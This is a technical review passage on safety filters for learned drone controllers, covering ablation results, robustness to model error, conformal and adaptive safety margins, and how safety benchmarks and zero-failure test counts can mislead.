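The researchers also tested versions of their learner without some of its parts. These tests used eight unseen courses and 400 attempts per speed.

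| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for straight-line progress | 51.75% | 35.00% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Reward for progress along the route | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Route reward and barrier reward | 84.50% | 94.00% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
| Both rewards and the filter | 88.75% | 100% | 75.00% | 47.50% |

The filter raised the success rate at every speed, by 4 to 23 percentage points. It helped most at 7 m/s, where the barrier reward no longer helped. It intervened on 13 per cent of steps across the complex simulated tests.

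Most of the lead over Ego-Planner at 5 m/s, however, came from the learner, which succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts without the filter. The courses were not identical to those in the benchmark, but this could hardly explain the planner's success rate of 0.62 per cent. The route reward alone added almost 33 percentage points at this speed, more than five times as much as the filter.

At 9 m/s, the complete system's success rate was only 3.75 points higher than that of the policy with the route reward and no safety features. The barrier reward lowered success by 6.5 points, and the filter added 10.25. Adding the filter to the policy without the barrier reward might have worked better, but the researchers did not test that combination.

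The filter is described as projecting commands onto a provably safe set, yet more than half of the attempts at 9 m/s failed. The success rate counts both crashes and stuck drones as failures, so some drones may have got stuck rather than crashed. The guarantee also has gaps. The filter cannot react to an obstacle the camera has not seen. Its optimisation problem includes no limit on acceleration, so a higher-order CBF can require more braking than the drone can produce, as the section on continuous filters explained.

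### Flights with the real drone

Indoors, the researchers compared their filtered learner with Ego-Planner V2 on a 15 m obstacle course, using three layouts at each speed. The planner collided more often at higher speeds, while the filtered learner stayed close to its target speed. Three layouts are too few to estimate a failure rate for either system.

A larger test covered only the filtered learner, with ten flights for each combination of speed and course. Every flight on the two easier courses succeeded. At 7 m/s, the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of flights on one of the two harder courses and 80 per cent on the other. At 5 m/s, it failed once on the hardest course. In a forest, a policy trained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 m.

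The system also avoided a slowly moving obstacle in all ten real flights, although it had trained only with stationary ones. In a simulation with many moving obstacles, it succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts. Most failures occurred when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view.

### A filter that also steers towards the goal

A policy trained in simple surroundings may fail in a crowded environment. Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tested whether a filter could prevent this without further training. Their policy reached its goal in 96 per cent of test flights in its training environment. They then moved it to an environment with about 200 times the obstacle density.

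Their filter combines a barrier function for obstacles with a Lyapunov function for progress,

V = ½‖p − p_goal‖²

where p is the drone's position. For a stationary goal, the filter asks for V̇ ≤ −k√V + δ, with δ as a slack variable. If δ is zero, the distance to the goal must shrink by at least k/√2 per unit of time. The barrier condition for obstacles has no slack.

The table gives the outcomes of 100 simulated flights to a stationary goal.

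| Version | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the area | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, one decision per second | 44 | 2 | 51 | 3 |
| Policy, ten decisions per second | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
| With the Lyapunov condition | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| With both conditions | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unfiltered policy's main problem was that the drone left the area. The Lyapunov condition almost eliminated these exits by pulling the drone towards its goal, but it also pulled the drone into obstacles, and collisions rose from 4 to 24. Adding the barrier and boundary conditions reduced collisions to 1. With a moving goal, the complete filter raised successes from 79 to 98, with 2 collisions.

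The remaining collisions disappeared when Naeem and Haque removed the drone's speed limit. This is because, by their analysis, the filter can always satisfy the barrier condition only if the drone's maximum speed is at least the speed of the obstacle's estimated centre plus the rate at which its estimated radius grows.

These results provide little evidence about how learners compare with planners, because the study included no planner. The filter contains its own rule for reaching the goal and receives 24 distance measurements from all directions, while the policy receives nine from the front. A simple command to fly straight at the goal might have worked nearly as well behind the same filter. The study didn't test this, so the learned policy's contribution is unknown. The simulation also treated the drone as a sphere moving at a constant altitude, so it left out the tilting that makes a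 real quadrotor slow to change direction.

### A barrier used only in training

*LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned policy with planners for teams of tiny drones. The Crazyflie drones have a 168 MHz processor and 192 kilobytes of memory, too little to run those planners. Each drone first computes a smooth path to its goal that ignores obstacles. The policy then follows this path while avoiding obstacles and other drones, using short-range distance sensors and radio messages from the drone's two nearest neighbours.

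During the later part of training, a barrier filter calculates a safe command, and the policy loses reward when its own command differs. No safety filter runs in flight, so the policy is a learner trained with penalties, though it has learned from a filter.

In simulation, teams of eight drones had to cross an obstacle field or swap sides within it, with 50 attempts per method at each task. The table gives the share of drones that arrived without a collision, then the share of attempts in which all eight did.

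| Method | Crossing | Swapping sides | Average speed, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN | 97.5%; 88% | 84.3%; 48% | 0.50 m/s |
| Ego-Swarm 2 | 95.0%; 78% | 86.0%; 44% | 0.92 m/s |
| HDSM | 76.5%; 30% | 73.5%; 34% | 0.41 m/s |

The planners had better sensors and far more information than LEARN. Ego-Swarm 2 uses depth cameras, HDSM uses a laser scanner, and both share planned trajectories between drones. LEARN still nearly matched or beat them, but it flew at about half the speed of Ego-Swarm 2, which made collisions easier to avoid. LEARN and Ego-Swarm 2 differed by five team successes in the crossing task and two in the swapping task, so the difference could be chance.

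In teams of 24, 88 per cent of LEARN's drones still completed the crossing, but all 24 did so in only 16 per cent of attempts. Ego-Swarm 2 stalled at that team size.

Chiu and colleagues credit the barrier reward with much of their success, but it helped greatly only when the critic used in training had a memory of earlier observations. With that critic, removing the reward lowered the team success rate from 88 to 33 per cent in the crossing and from 48 to 14 per cent in the swap. Without the memory, the crossing rate was 75.5 per cent both with and without the reward, and the swap rate was 34 per cent with it and 30 per cent without.

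The policy also flew on six real drones, indoors and outdoors, with almost no collisions. These flights included no comparison with a planner because neither planner could run on the same hardware. For a drone this small, the learner's main advantage is that it can run on the drone's processor.

### Which comparisons were equal

| Study | Filter in flight | Conventional method | Same sensing or information | Same constraints |
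|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | No | Two optimal controllers | Yes, in simulation | Same gates, different objectives |
| Kunapuli and colleagues | No | Geometric controller | Yes | Yes, but without obstacles |
| *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter* | Yes | Ego-Planner | Each method kept its own inputs | Same target speeds, but no filter on the planner |
| Naeem and Haque | Yes | None | No comparison | No comparison |
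| Chiu and colleagues | No, only in the training reward | Ego-Swarm 2 and HDSM | The planners had richer sensing | Different speeds |

None of these studies compares a filtered learner with a planner that has the same sensors and safety constraints. The high-speed study could come close to this comparison with one more experiment. Researchers would give Ego-Planner and the learner the same depth images, tune each for every target speed, and fly both with and without the filter. If the planner succeeded at 5 m/s with the filter, much of the learner's lead would come from the planner's lack of a filter. If the planner still failed, the cause would be its planning, mapping or delays, and the case for replacing it with a learner would be much stronger.

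## Whether the protection holds when the model is wrong

A safety filter makes even a learned policy depend on a model of the robot. The hard guarantees in earlier sections all hold only if the model, together with a stated allowance for error, covers everything the real robot can do.

Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to allow for model error. Engineers can give the error a probability distribution or treat it as a disturbance from a bounded set, as in the predictive filter that plans with sets of possible states. The bounded set must cover every source of error, including gusts, worn propellers and an incorrect mass in the model.

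A safety margin replaces the set with a single number, ρ. For a control barrier function in discrete time, the filter requires

predicted h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₖ) + ρ

where η limits how fast h may fall. Suppose h is 10 cm, η = 0.5 and ρ = 2 cm. The predicted value must then be at least 7 cm. If the model overestimates h by no more than 2 cm, the real value is at least 5 cm and the barrier condition holds. If the model overestimates it by 8 cm, the drone may already have left the safe set.

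### Why a calibrated margin can fail

Engineers often calibrate the margin on recorded data. They compare the model's predictions with what the robot did and choose a margin that contains, say, 95 per cent of the errors. This share is called the margin's coverage.

Kushwaha and Biron tested whether such margins still work for policies other than the one used to collect the data. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the robot with a longer list of features that change approximately linearly over time. They collected the data by running a trained policy with small random changes to its commands. On new flights by the same policy, the margin covered 94 to 96 per cent of errors. On other trained quadrotor policies, median coverage was between 31 and 80 per cent, depending on the task, and the lowest coverage was 3 per cent. Coverage was lower for policies whose commands differed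 more from the original policy's.

This happened because only about 3 per cent of the variance in the commands was independent of the robot's state. The fitting method therefore could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that had prompted it.

For example, suppose a drone's speed towards a wall follows vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.1uₖ, and the policy that collects the data always chooses u = −2v. The speed then falls by 20 per cent at each step. The model vₖ₊₁ = 0.8vₖ, in which commands have no effect, fits these data perfectly. So does vₖ₊₁ = 0.6vₖ − 0.1uₖ, in which braking makes the drone speed up. All three equations give the same predictions until a new policy chooses a different command. In the real study, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by 37, 352, 92 and −238 per cent. The −238 per cent error reversed the direction of that motor's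 effect in the model.

Kushwaha and Biron then collected data with much larger random changes to the commands. Median coverage on the quadrotor tasks rose to between 88 and 96 per cent, although the worst policy on one task still had only 18 per cent. They also kept the bad model and recalibrated its margin on a new policy's data. This restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large, and the drone often had too little thrust to satisfy the altitude constraints.

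Better data helped less on two simulated running robots, where median coverage reached only 64 and 53 per cent. Kushwaha and Biron suspect that the model could not represent contact with the ground. For these robots, they adjusted the margin after every training step:

ρ ← ρ + γ(0.95 − c)

Here c is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the change. A miss raises the margin 19 times as much as a success lowers it, so the margin settles where it covers about 95 per cent of errors. With this adjustment, the robots broke their speed limit on 2.4 and 0.0 per cent of steps, compared with 31.9 and 72.3 per cent with a fixed margin.

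Low coverage is less dangerous when the robot rarely approaches a limit. The filtered quadrotors were close enough to a limit for an excessive error to matter on at most 3 per cent of steps, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1 per cent of steps.

### A quadrotor that is 5 per cent heavier

A model can also become wrong after training, for example when a drone picks up a load. Kushwaha and Biron changed their simulated quadrotor in several ways and retested the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of episodes that violated a constraint the filter was supposed to enforce, first for hovering in three dimensions and then for following a path.

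| Change | Filtered learner | Fixed penalty | Learned multiplier | Unconstrained learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% heavier | 100; 100 | 65; 73 | 100; 100 | 100; 100 |
| 5% lighter | 26; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 61; 0 |
| Downward force, 3% of weight | 0; 0 | 1; 16 | 0; 0 | 18; 69 |
| Commands delayed by one step | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |

The filter handled the steady downward force but not the extra weight. On the heavier drone, the learner with a fixed penalty did better, even without a filter. Its return had been lower under normal conditions, so it may have kept a larger safety margin.

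The simulated drone could vary its thrust by only 10 per cent above or below the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of the available increase. Its maximum upward acceleration fell from 0.98 to 0.47 m/s², so stopping a descent of 0.5 m/s took 27 cm instead of 13 cm.

Kushwaha and Biron tested whether the learned model caused the failures by replacing it with the simulator's own physical model, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier drone still fell below its altitude floor in every episode. The clearest improvement was for the lighter drone in hover, where unsafe episodes fell from 26 to 4 per cent. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the changes to the drone, together with its limited thrust, caused the failures, rather than the learned model.

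However, the physical model still assumed the original mass, so this test doesn't show how well a filter that knew the true mass could have performed. Another of their results suggests the drone usually had enough thrust if the filter acted earlier. When they chose larger margins by testing on a mixture of changed conditions, only 0 to 16 per cent of the heavier drone's episodes were unsafe, depending on the policy. The average return across the mixture even rose slightly, from 184 to 188, because fewer flights failed.

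### Robust and adaptive filters

A robust filter assumes the worst case in a fixed set of conditions. In the first section's tailwind example, it would keep the longer stopping distance even in calm air. An adaptive filter estimates the current conditions and can use the shorter distance when it is safe, but if conditions change, the filter is vulnerable until it detects the change.

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its filter tightens the constraints while its estimates are uncertain and relaxes them as the estimates improve. In a simulation of a quadrotor about 59 per cent heavier than its model, an ordinary backup filter intervened too late and the drone broke the altitude limit, but the adaptive filter kept it within the limit. This drone must have had far more spare thrust than the one that failed with 5 per cent extra weight.

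Instead of refining one estimate, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, keep a large bank of candidate models. At each control step, their filter does the following:

1. It compares each model's predictions with the last few measurements.
2. It keeps every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the best one.
3. It looks for the command closest to the nominal action that satisfies the barrier condition under all the models it kept.

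The filter uses only the best model when the tolerance is zero, and becomes a robust filter for the whole bank of models when the tolerance is very large. Measurements drop out of the comparison after a fraction of a second, so they cannot delay the response to a sudden change for long.

The main test simulated a quadrotor descending through five gates with an unknown load of 30 per cent of its mass, while the wind repeatedly reversed. Each filter started from the same 26 random positions.

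| Filter | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank of models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with robust bounds | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive, L1 method | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Adaptive, disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust, fixed worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter had a perfect safety record only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The comparison also favoured the bank because its models included the effect of extra mass on the drone's response to thrust, while the three adaptive competitors estimated only an unknown outside force. All of the competitors' collisions came after the filter found no acceptable command and passed on the nominal one, so a better fallback might have prevented some of them.

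The bank's safety proof requires the filter to keep at least one model that is no more optimistic than reality and to find a command that satisfies every model it keeps. AL-Sunni and colleagues leave methods for ensuring these conditions to future work.

### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction calculates a margin from past errors without assuming anything about the model. It ranks the n recorded errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the margin, where α is the permitted chance that a new error exceeds the margin. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error.

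The next error then has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling within the margin, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A new policy breaks this assumption because it takes the robot to different states. The filter also breaks it, because changing the margin changes the commands.

Extending the guarantee to a whole flight also requires a lot of data. If the risks at each step are added up, keeping the total chance of a miss over 500 steps below 5 per cent means limiting each step's risk to 0.01 per cent. Conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 recorded errors for that, and with fewer it gives an infinite margin. Kushwaha and Biron had too few for any of their cart-and-pole and quadrotor tasks, so they instead tested the finished controllers on fresh episodes, which the next section covers.

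Adaptive conformal inference drops the exchangeability assumption. It changes the miss rate used to calculate the margin after every step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + λ(α − eₖ)

where eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the learning rate. Each miss lowers αₖ, which increases the margin. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this rule to decide when a learned filter should switch to its fallback controller. They call the result a soft guarantee, because it limits only the average miss rate over time. After T steps, that average can differ from α by as much as

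(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT)

With α and α₁ both at 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the difference can be 19 percentage points after 500 steps. It falls below 1 point only after about 10,000 steps. The misses could also all occur near obstacles, where they are most dangerous.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calibrates a margin on data from the current policy, then adds an allowance for how much the next policy could change the errors. Under its assumptions, the next policy's whole trajectory stays safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data.

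### Learning the model during operation

A drone can also correct its model as it flies. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with an adaptive conformal margin. The simulated quadrotor started with a model that underestimated its mass by 20 per cent and left out the wind. It had to approach a point close to its altitude limit while it learned.

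With the margin, the drone stayed within its limits throughout training in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, but with the same learned model and barrier, the drone exceeded its limits in every run. The violations were small, with the worst averaging 0.029 on a scale where the barrier function's maximum is 1, so a modest margin was enough to prevent them in nearly every run.

The designers allowed a failure probability of 2 per cent per step. Two failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7 per cent per run. Their proof also assumes that the adaptive margin covers each step with 98 per cent probability, but the adaptive method guarantees that coverage only as a long-run average.

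Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, try to keep the robot where its learned model is reliable. They train several networks on the same data and use disagreement between them as a sign that data are lacking. Their measure of certainty is, in one dimension,

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

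A predictive filter accepts only plans that stay above a chosen level of certainty, and it requires every state the robot might reach to satisfy the constraints. For example, certainty is 0.25 if the noise variance is 1 and the disagreement variance is 3. The robot starts near the behaviour of a safe initial controller, and its permitted region grows as it collects data.

The proof assumes that the networks never underestimate the noise and have negligible bias wherever certainty is high. Networks can agree and still be wrong, so agreement alone does not show that this assumption holds. In tests of a simplified version, exploration was substantially safer than with earlier neural-network filters, and performance matched that of the same kind of learner without a filter.

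### Errors in perception and position

A safety filter can fail even with a perfect model of motion if the drone's position estimate is wrong. Many drones estimate their position by combining camera and motion-sensor data, a method called visual-inertial odometry. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, note that the uncertainty in this estimate grows between global position updates. If the estimate drifts by 1 cm per second, the filter needs 60 cm of extra clearance after a minute without an update, which could prevent the drone from using a narrow passage.

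Daş and colleagues therefore adjust the margin during operation. Their program samples possible true positions around the estimate, calculates how much the filter's command would vary among them, and chooses the margin accordingly. This method performed better than existing robust filters on a tracked ground vehicle, but they did not test it on a drone.

A safety filter can fail in flight if it ignores errors in the drone's estimated position. In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022), a real Crazyflie drone had to follow a figure-eight that crossed a physical barrier. The drone slowed down but still hit the barrier when the filter treated the estimated position as exact, and it stayed clear when the filter allowed for estimation error.

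A filter can use its knowledge of sensor error either to restrict the policy's actions or to correct what the policy observes. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches in simulated city airspace with about 65 delivery drones per episode. Each drone could only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. An adversary shifted reported positions by up to 60 m in each direction and altered reported speeds, so that dangerous encounters looked safe.

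Both filters calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports. The action filter then checked the policy's command against a barrier condition, while the observation filter gave the policy that situation as its input. The action filter barely changed the number of near collisions, defined as two drones coming within 100 m of each other. The observation filter reduced them from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode on average, and from 0.67 to 0.08 under the most severe interference.

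Zongo and Wei explain that the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that the action filter disrupted these manoeuvres by looking only one step ahead. A filter with a longer horizon or finer speed control might have done better. The observation filter offers no guarantee of its own, because it relies on the policy to react sensibly. With accurate navigation, it raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, although that is only about six more events in 100 episodes.

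### Delay

Delay lengthens a drone's stopping distance, but a short delay does not affect every robot equally. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a one-step delay caused no violations for the filtered quadrotors. On the two cart-and-pole tasks, it led to violations in 93 and 100 per cent of episodes, even when the filter used the accurate physical model. The unfiltered learners trained with the same algorithm failed in 77 to 100 per cent.

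A designer can account for known delays when defining the safe set. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor with a 0.10-second control delay. The researchers fitted 108 turning responses and found a further lag of 0.047 seconds and a maximum turning rate of 3.05 radians per second. With these figures, changing the direction of thrust by 30 degrees takes 0.32 seconds, during which a drone at 5 m/s covers 1.6 m. A filter that assumes instant turning would leave out this distance.

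### From simulation to the real drone

The clearest real-flight comparison of a fixed and an adaptive model comes from AL-Sunni and colleagues. A fan blew a Crazyflie drone towards an obstacle as it flew past to a goal. The drone crossed the safety boundary in six of eight flights when the safety filter used a fixed model, but never when it used an adaptive bank of 250,000 models. The filters were otherwise the same, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The fixed-model filter also failed when the drone hovered in the wind and when it carried a swinging load. The nominal controller was conventional, so these flights did not test whether a learned policy would be harder for the filter to keep safe.

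Liu and colleagues flew their quadrotor three times along a line through a group of nine cylinders, and the filter steered it around them. As in the Crazyflie flights with the bank of models, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The filter also had the cylinders' locations.

Motion capture removes most of the sensing error, so these flights mainly test the filter's model of motion. The high-speed flights in the previous section, some of which failed, were a harder test because the filter relied on a depth camera to detect obstacles.

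## What benchmark scores and violation counts can show

Most results in earlier sections come from simulation, and many of the studies behind them use a benchmark, a shared set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. A benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but its scores depend on which violations it counts and which controllers it includes.

### The main test suites

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for learners that must respect constraints while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes 18 constrained tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each step with an unsafe interaction, such as touching a pillar, counts as one violation. The obstacles move to new places at the start of every episode, so a learner cannot succeed by memorising a route.

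Ray and colleagues recommend three scores: the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. They rank every learner that exceeds the cost limit below every learner that meets it, whatever their returns. In their tests, CPO earned 78 per cent of an unconstrained learner's return, while two Lagrangian learners earned only 24 and 33 per cent. But CPO ranked below the Lagrangian learners because its excess over the cost limit was 59 per cent of the unconstrained learner's excess, compared with about 2 to 3 per cent for theirs.

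*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite with speed limits, camera images, tasks for several agents and more robots, and added a library of 16 learning algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved similar tasks to graphics processors. Its full comparison took two weeks, and the paper estimates that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed almost a year. All three suites compare learners only with other learners.

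*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark suite meant to bring control engineers and machine learning researchers together. It gives every controller access to the robot's equations of motion, so it can include MPC and safety filters as well as learned controllers. Its original tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor in one or two dimensions. Later work also uses a quadrotor from the suite that flies in three dimensions.

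*Safe-Aviary* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, adapts an existing drone simulator for building quadrotor filters. It trains the fallback controller with an adversarial algorithm, in which an opponent learns to cause failures. The resulting filters reduced violations. An opponent can find dangerous disturbances that random tests would almost never produce, but its success rate is a poor measure of how often a drone would fail in ordinary weather.

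| Suite | What it compares | Main scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Learners | Return, cost per episode, cost during training |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Learners | Return, cost relative to a limit |
| CRAX | Learners | Return, cost relative to a limit |
| safe-control-gym | Optimal controllers, MPC, learners and filters | Tracking error, data used, time in violation, robustness |
| Safe-Aviary | Learned filters for quadrotors | Violations |

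### How a policy with violations can count as safe

Ji and colleagues count a policy as compliant if its average cost is at most 25 per episode. When each unsafe step costs 1, a policy can break the constraint on 25 steps of every episode and still meet this limit. It can also break the constraint on 250 steps of one episode in ten, if it never does so in the other nine. The easiest CRAX tasks use the same limit, and even the learner that ignored costs counted as safe on two of the eight.

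The cost limit also differs between studies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the tolerance to zero and reports a probability of safety. A policy with an average cost of 5 would be safe under the limit of 10 but unsafe under zero tolerance.

A cost budget puts safety filters at a disadvantage. A filter is designed to prevent every violation, whereas a cost-trained learner can incur costs up to the budget of 25 to get a higher return. If both meet the limit and the benchmark ranks them by return, the ranking doesn't count the violations the filter prevented. Ray and colleagues' third score partly corrects this because it counts every cost during training, including those within the budget.

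Methods that penalise each violation separately can also perform poorly when a benchmark limits total cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a version of its method with a fixed penalty either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward on one Safety-Gymnasium task. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between its definition of safety and the benchmark's.

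Even with the same limit, whether a method passes can depend on its implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their version of FOCOPS, a cost-trained learner, with the original code on a task where a car drives to goals. Their version passed, with a cost of 0.93 times the limit. The original failed, with a cost of 2.45 times the limit, but its return was about 50 per cent higher.

### Defects in a benchmark

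When Kushwaha and Biron audited their own earlier work, they found that safe-control-gym replaced the quadrotor's configured starting conditions with its own defaults without warning. As a result, about a third of episodes with the two-dimensional quadrotor and two thirds with the three-dimensional one started outside the angle limit. No controller can prevent a violation that exists before its first command, so even a perfect filter would have appeared unsafe in most of the three-dimensional episodes.

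The default figure-eight path for the three-dimensional quadrotor also exceeded the speed limit on 41 per cent of its steps. A controller that followed it perfectly would have broken the limit just as often, while a less accurate one might have scored better on safety by falling behind. Kushwaha and Biron scaled the path by 0.7 to make it feasible and started every episode in the middle half of each permitted range. Their corrected test is fairer, but it does not show how well a filter works when a flight begins close to a limit.

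An infeasible path can be a useful test if researchers choose it deliberately. Yuan and colleagues gave their controllers an "impossible" path that went outside the permitted area, to see how each would trade tracking accuracy against safety. The results become misleading when readers treat the unavoidable violations as evidence about the controller.

Kushwaha and Biron repeated every experiment and withdrew several claims from the first two versions of their paper.

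| Earlier claim | What the repeated study found |
|---|---|
| No violations on the cart-and-pole tasks | One of the earlier learners broke a constraint on about 14% of steps |
| 96.8% fewer violations in quadrotor tracking | The figure came from the unsafe starts and the infeasible path |
| Safety at every step without lower performance | The guarantee has conditions, and strict margins greatly reduced return on running robots |
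| The margin predicts how well the filter works | With one fixed margin, coverage ranged from 0.3% to 95%, depending on the policy |
| Mathematical guarantees for whole episodes | The proofs needed an assumption that fails when the policy changes |

They also withdrew a claim about how best to train the critic. With a new learner, the filter did prevent all violations of its constraints on the cart-and-pole tasks, so part of the first claim held. The 96.8 per cent figure shows that a large relative reduction may mean little when the starting rate is inflated, so studies should report the absolute rates too.

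### Protected constraints and all constraints

A filter can enforce only the constraints engineers have written into it. In the corrected three-dimensional tracking task, Kushwaha and Biron's filter enforced only the minimum altitude, but the benchmark also limited the drone's speed, angles and rotation rates. The table shows how the choice of constraints affects the results. LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is an optimal controller for a linear model, and PID is a simple controller that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

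| Controller | Return | Episodes below the altitude floor | Steps that broke any constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered learner | 213 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Unconstrained learner | 212 | 2% | 12.2% |
| Learner with fixed penalty | 192 | 0% | 0% |
| Learner with learned multiplier | 204 | 0% | 0% |
| Filter and learned multiplier | 204 | 0% | 0% |
| LQR | 100 | 4% | 59.7% |
| PID | 25 | 4% | 69.8% |

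The filtered learner was as safe as the cost-trained learners on the altitude floor and earned more return, but across all the constraints it was about as unsafe as the unconstrained learner. Adding a learned multiplier for the remaining constraints removed the violations but lowered the return to exactly that of the learner with a multiplier and no filter. The filtered learner's apparent advantage in return therefore came with violations that the cost-trained learners had to avoid.

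The filter's zero violations in these final tests are weak evidence that it works, because the constraint was easy to satisfy. The filter changed the command on 0.0 per cent of steps, to one decimal place, and even the unconstrained learner rarely dropped below the floor. The PID controller hardly tracked the path, yet it stayed above the floor in 96 per cent of episodes.

Protecting more constraints can increase the share of episodes that break a protected constraint. When Kushwaha and Biron added constraints on the drone's yaw angle and forward speed to the filter, that share rose to 20.8 per cent, but the share of steps that broke any of the benchmark's constraints fell from 12.6 to 10.1 per cent. Reporting only the protected constraints would therefore make the drone seem much less safe after the change.

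The filter did much better on the cart-and-pole tasks, where it prevented every violation. The learner with a multiplier broke a protected constraint in 3.6 per cent of episodes on the first task and 9.6 per cent on the second. The violation rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per episode. On the second task, the unconstrained learner broke some constraint on 5.3 per cent of steps, but in at least 58 per cent of episodes.

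Kushwaha and Biron then chose two navigation tasks where the filter covered every constraint the benchmark scored, and found that the better method still depended on the task. In the first, a robot had to circle inside a square. The filtered learner never left the square and earned a return of 35. The learner with a multiplier earned 41 but was unsafe in 11 per cent of episodes. In the second, the robot ran along a corridor and had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter looked only one step ahead, so it often reacted too late. The filtered learner was unsafe in 26 per cent of episodes, compared with 16 per cent for the learner with a multiplier, and their returns were almost equal.

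### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a policy completes n test episodes without a failure. Its true failure probability p may still be above zero. If the episodes are independent and come from the same conditions, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

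p ≈ 3/n

Kushwaha and Biron tested five policies per method on 50 episodes each. With zero failures in 250 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. Yun and colleagues used 10,000 test episodes, and with zero failures in that many, the rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. A table would show both results as "100 per cent safe", although the second upper limit is forty times lower.

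Testing alone cannot establish the reliability that aviation expects. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours of flight without a failure. Yun and colleagues rely on a proof as well as tests, but the proof assumes that the drone's equations of motion are known and free of random disturbances. Their 10,000 episodes cannot show how the drone would behave if those equations were wrong.

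The bound also requires independent episodes. The steps of one flight don't count as separate tests, because a drone that is safe at one step will probably be safe at the next. Repeating one starting state in a simulator without randomness also adds no evidence, because the result is the same every time.

### Why pooled seeds describe an average

Researchers usually train several policies with different random seeds, then combine their test episodes. If five policies have failure probabilities p₁ to p₅ and each flies 50 episodes, the probability of no failures at all is

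(1 − p₁)⁵⁰ (1 − p₂)⁵⁰ … (1 − p₅)⁵⁰ ≤ (1 − p̄)²⁵⁰

where p̄ is the average of the five probabilities. The inequality holds because a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The bound of 1.2 per cent therefore applies to p̄, not to each policy.

Suppose four of the policies never fail and the fifth fails on 5 per cent of flights. The average failure rate is 1 per cent, which is within the bound, but a drone running the fifth policy would fail five times as often. That policy has an 8 per cent chance of completing its 50 test flights without a failure. For a single policy, 50 episodes without a failure support only an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. For one of Yun and colleagues' policies, with 1,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent.

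An average can also hide a failed training run. When Kushwaha and Biron trained the critic on executed actions, one of the five learners failed. It broke a protected constraint in 92 per cent of its episodes, but the average over all five was 18 per cent. Reporting the worst learner's rate next to the average makes such failures visible.

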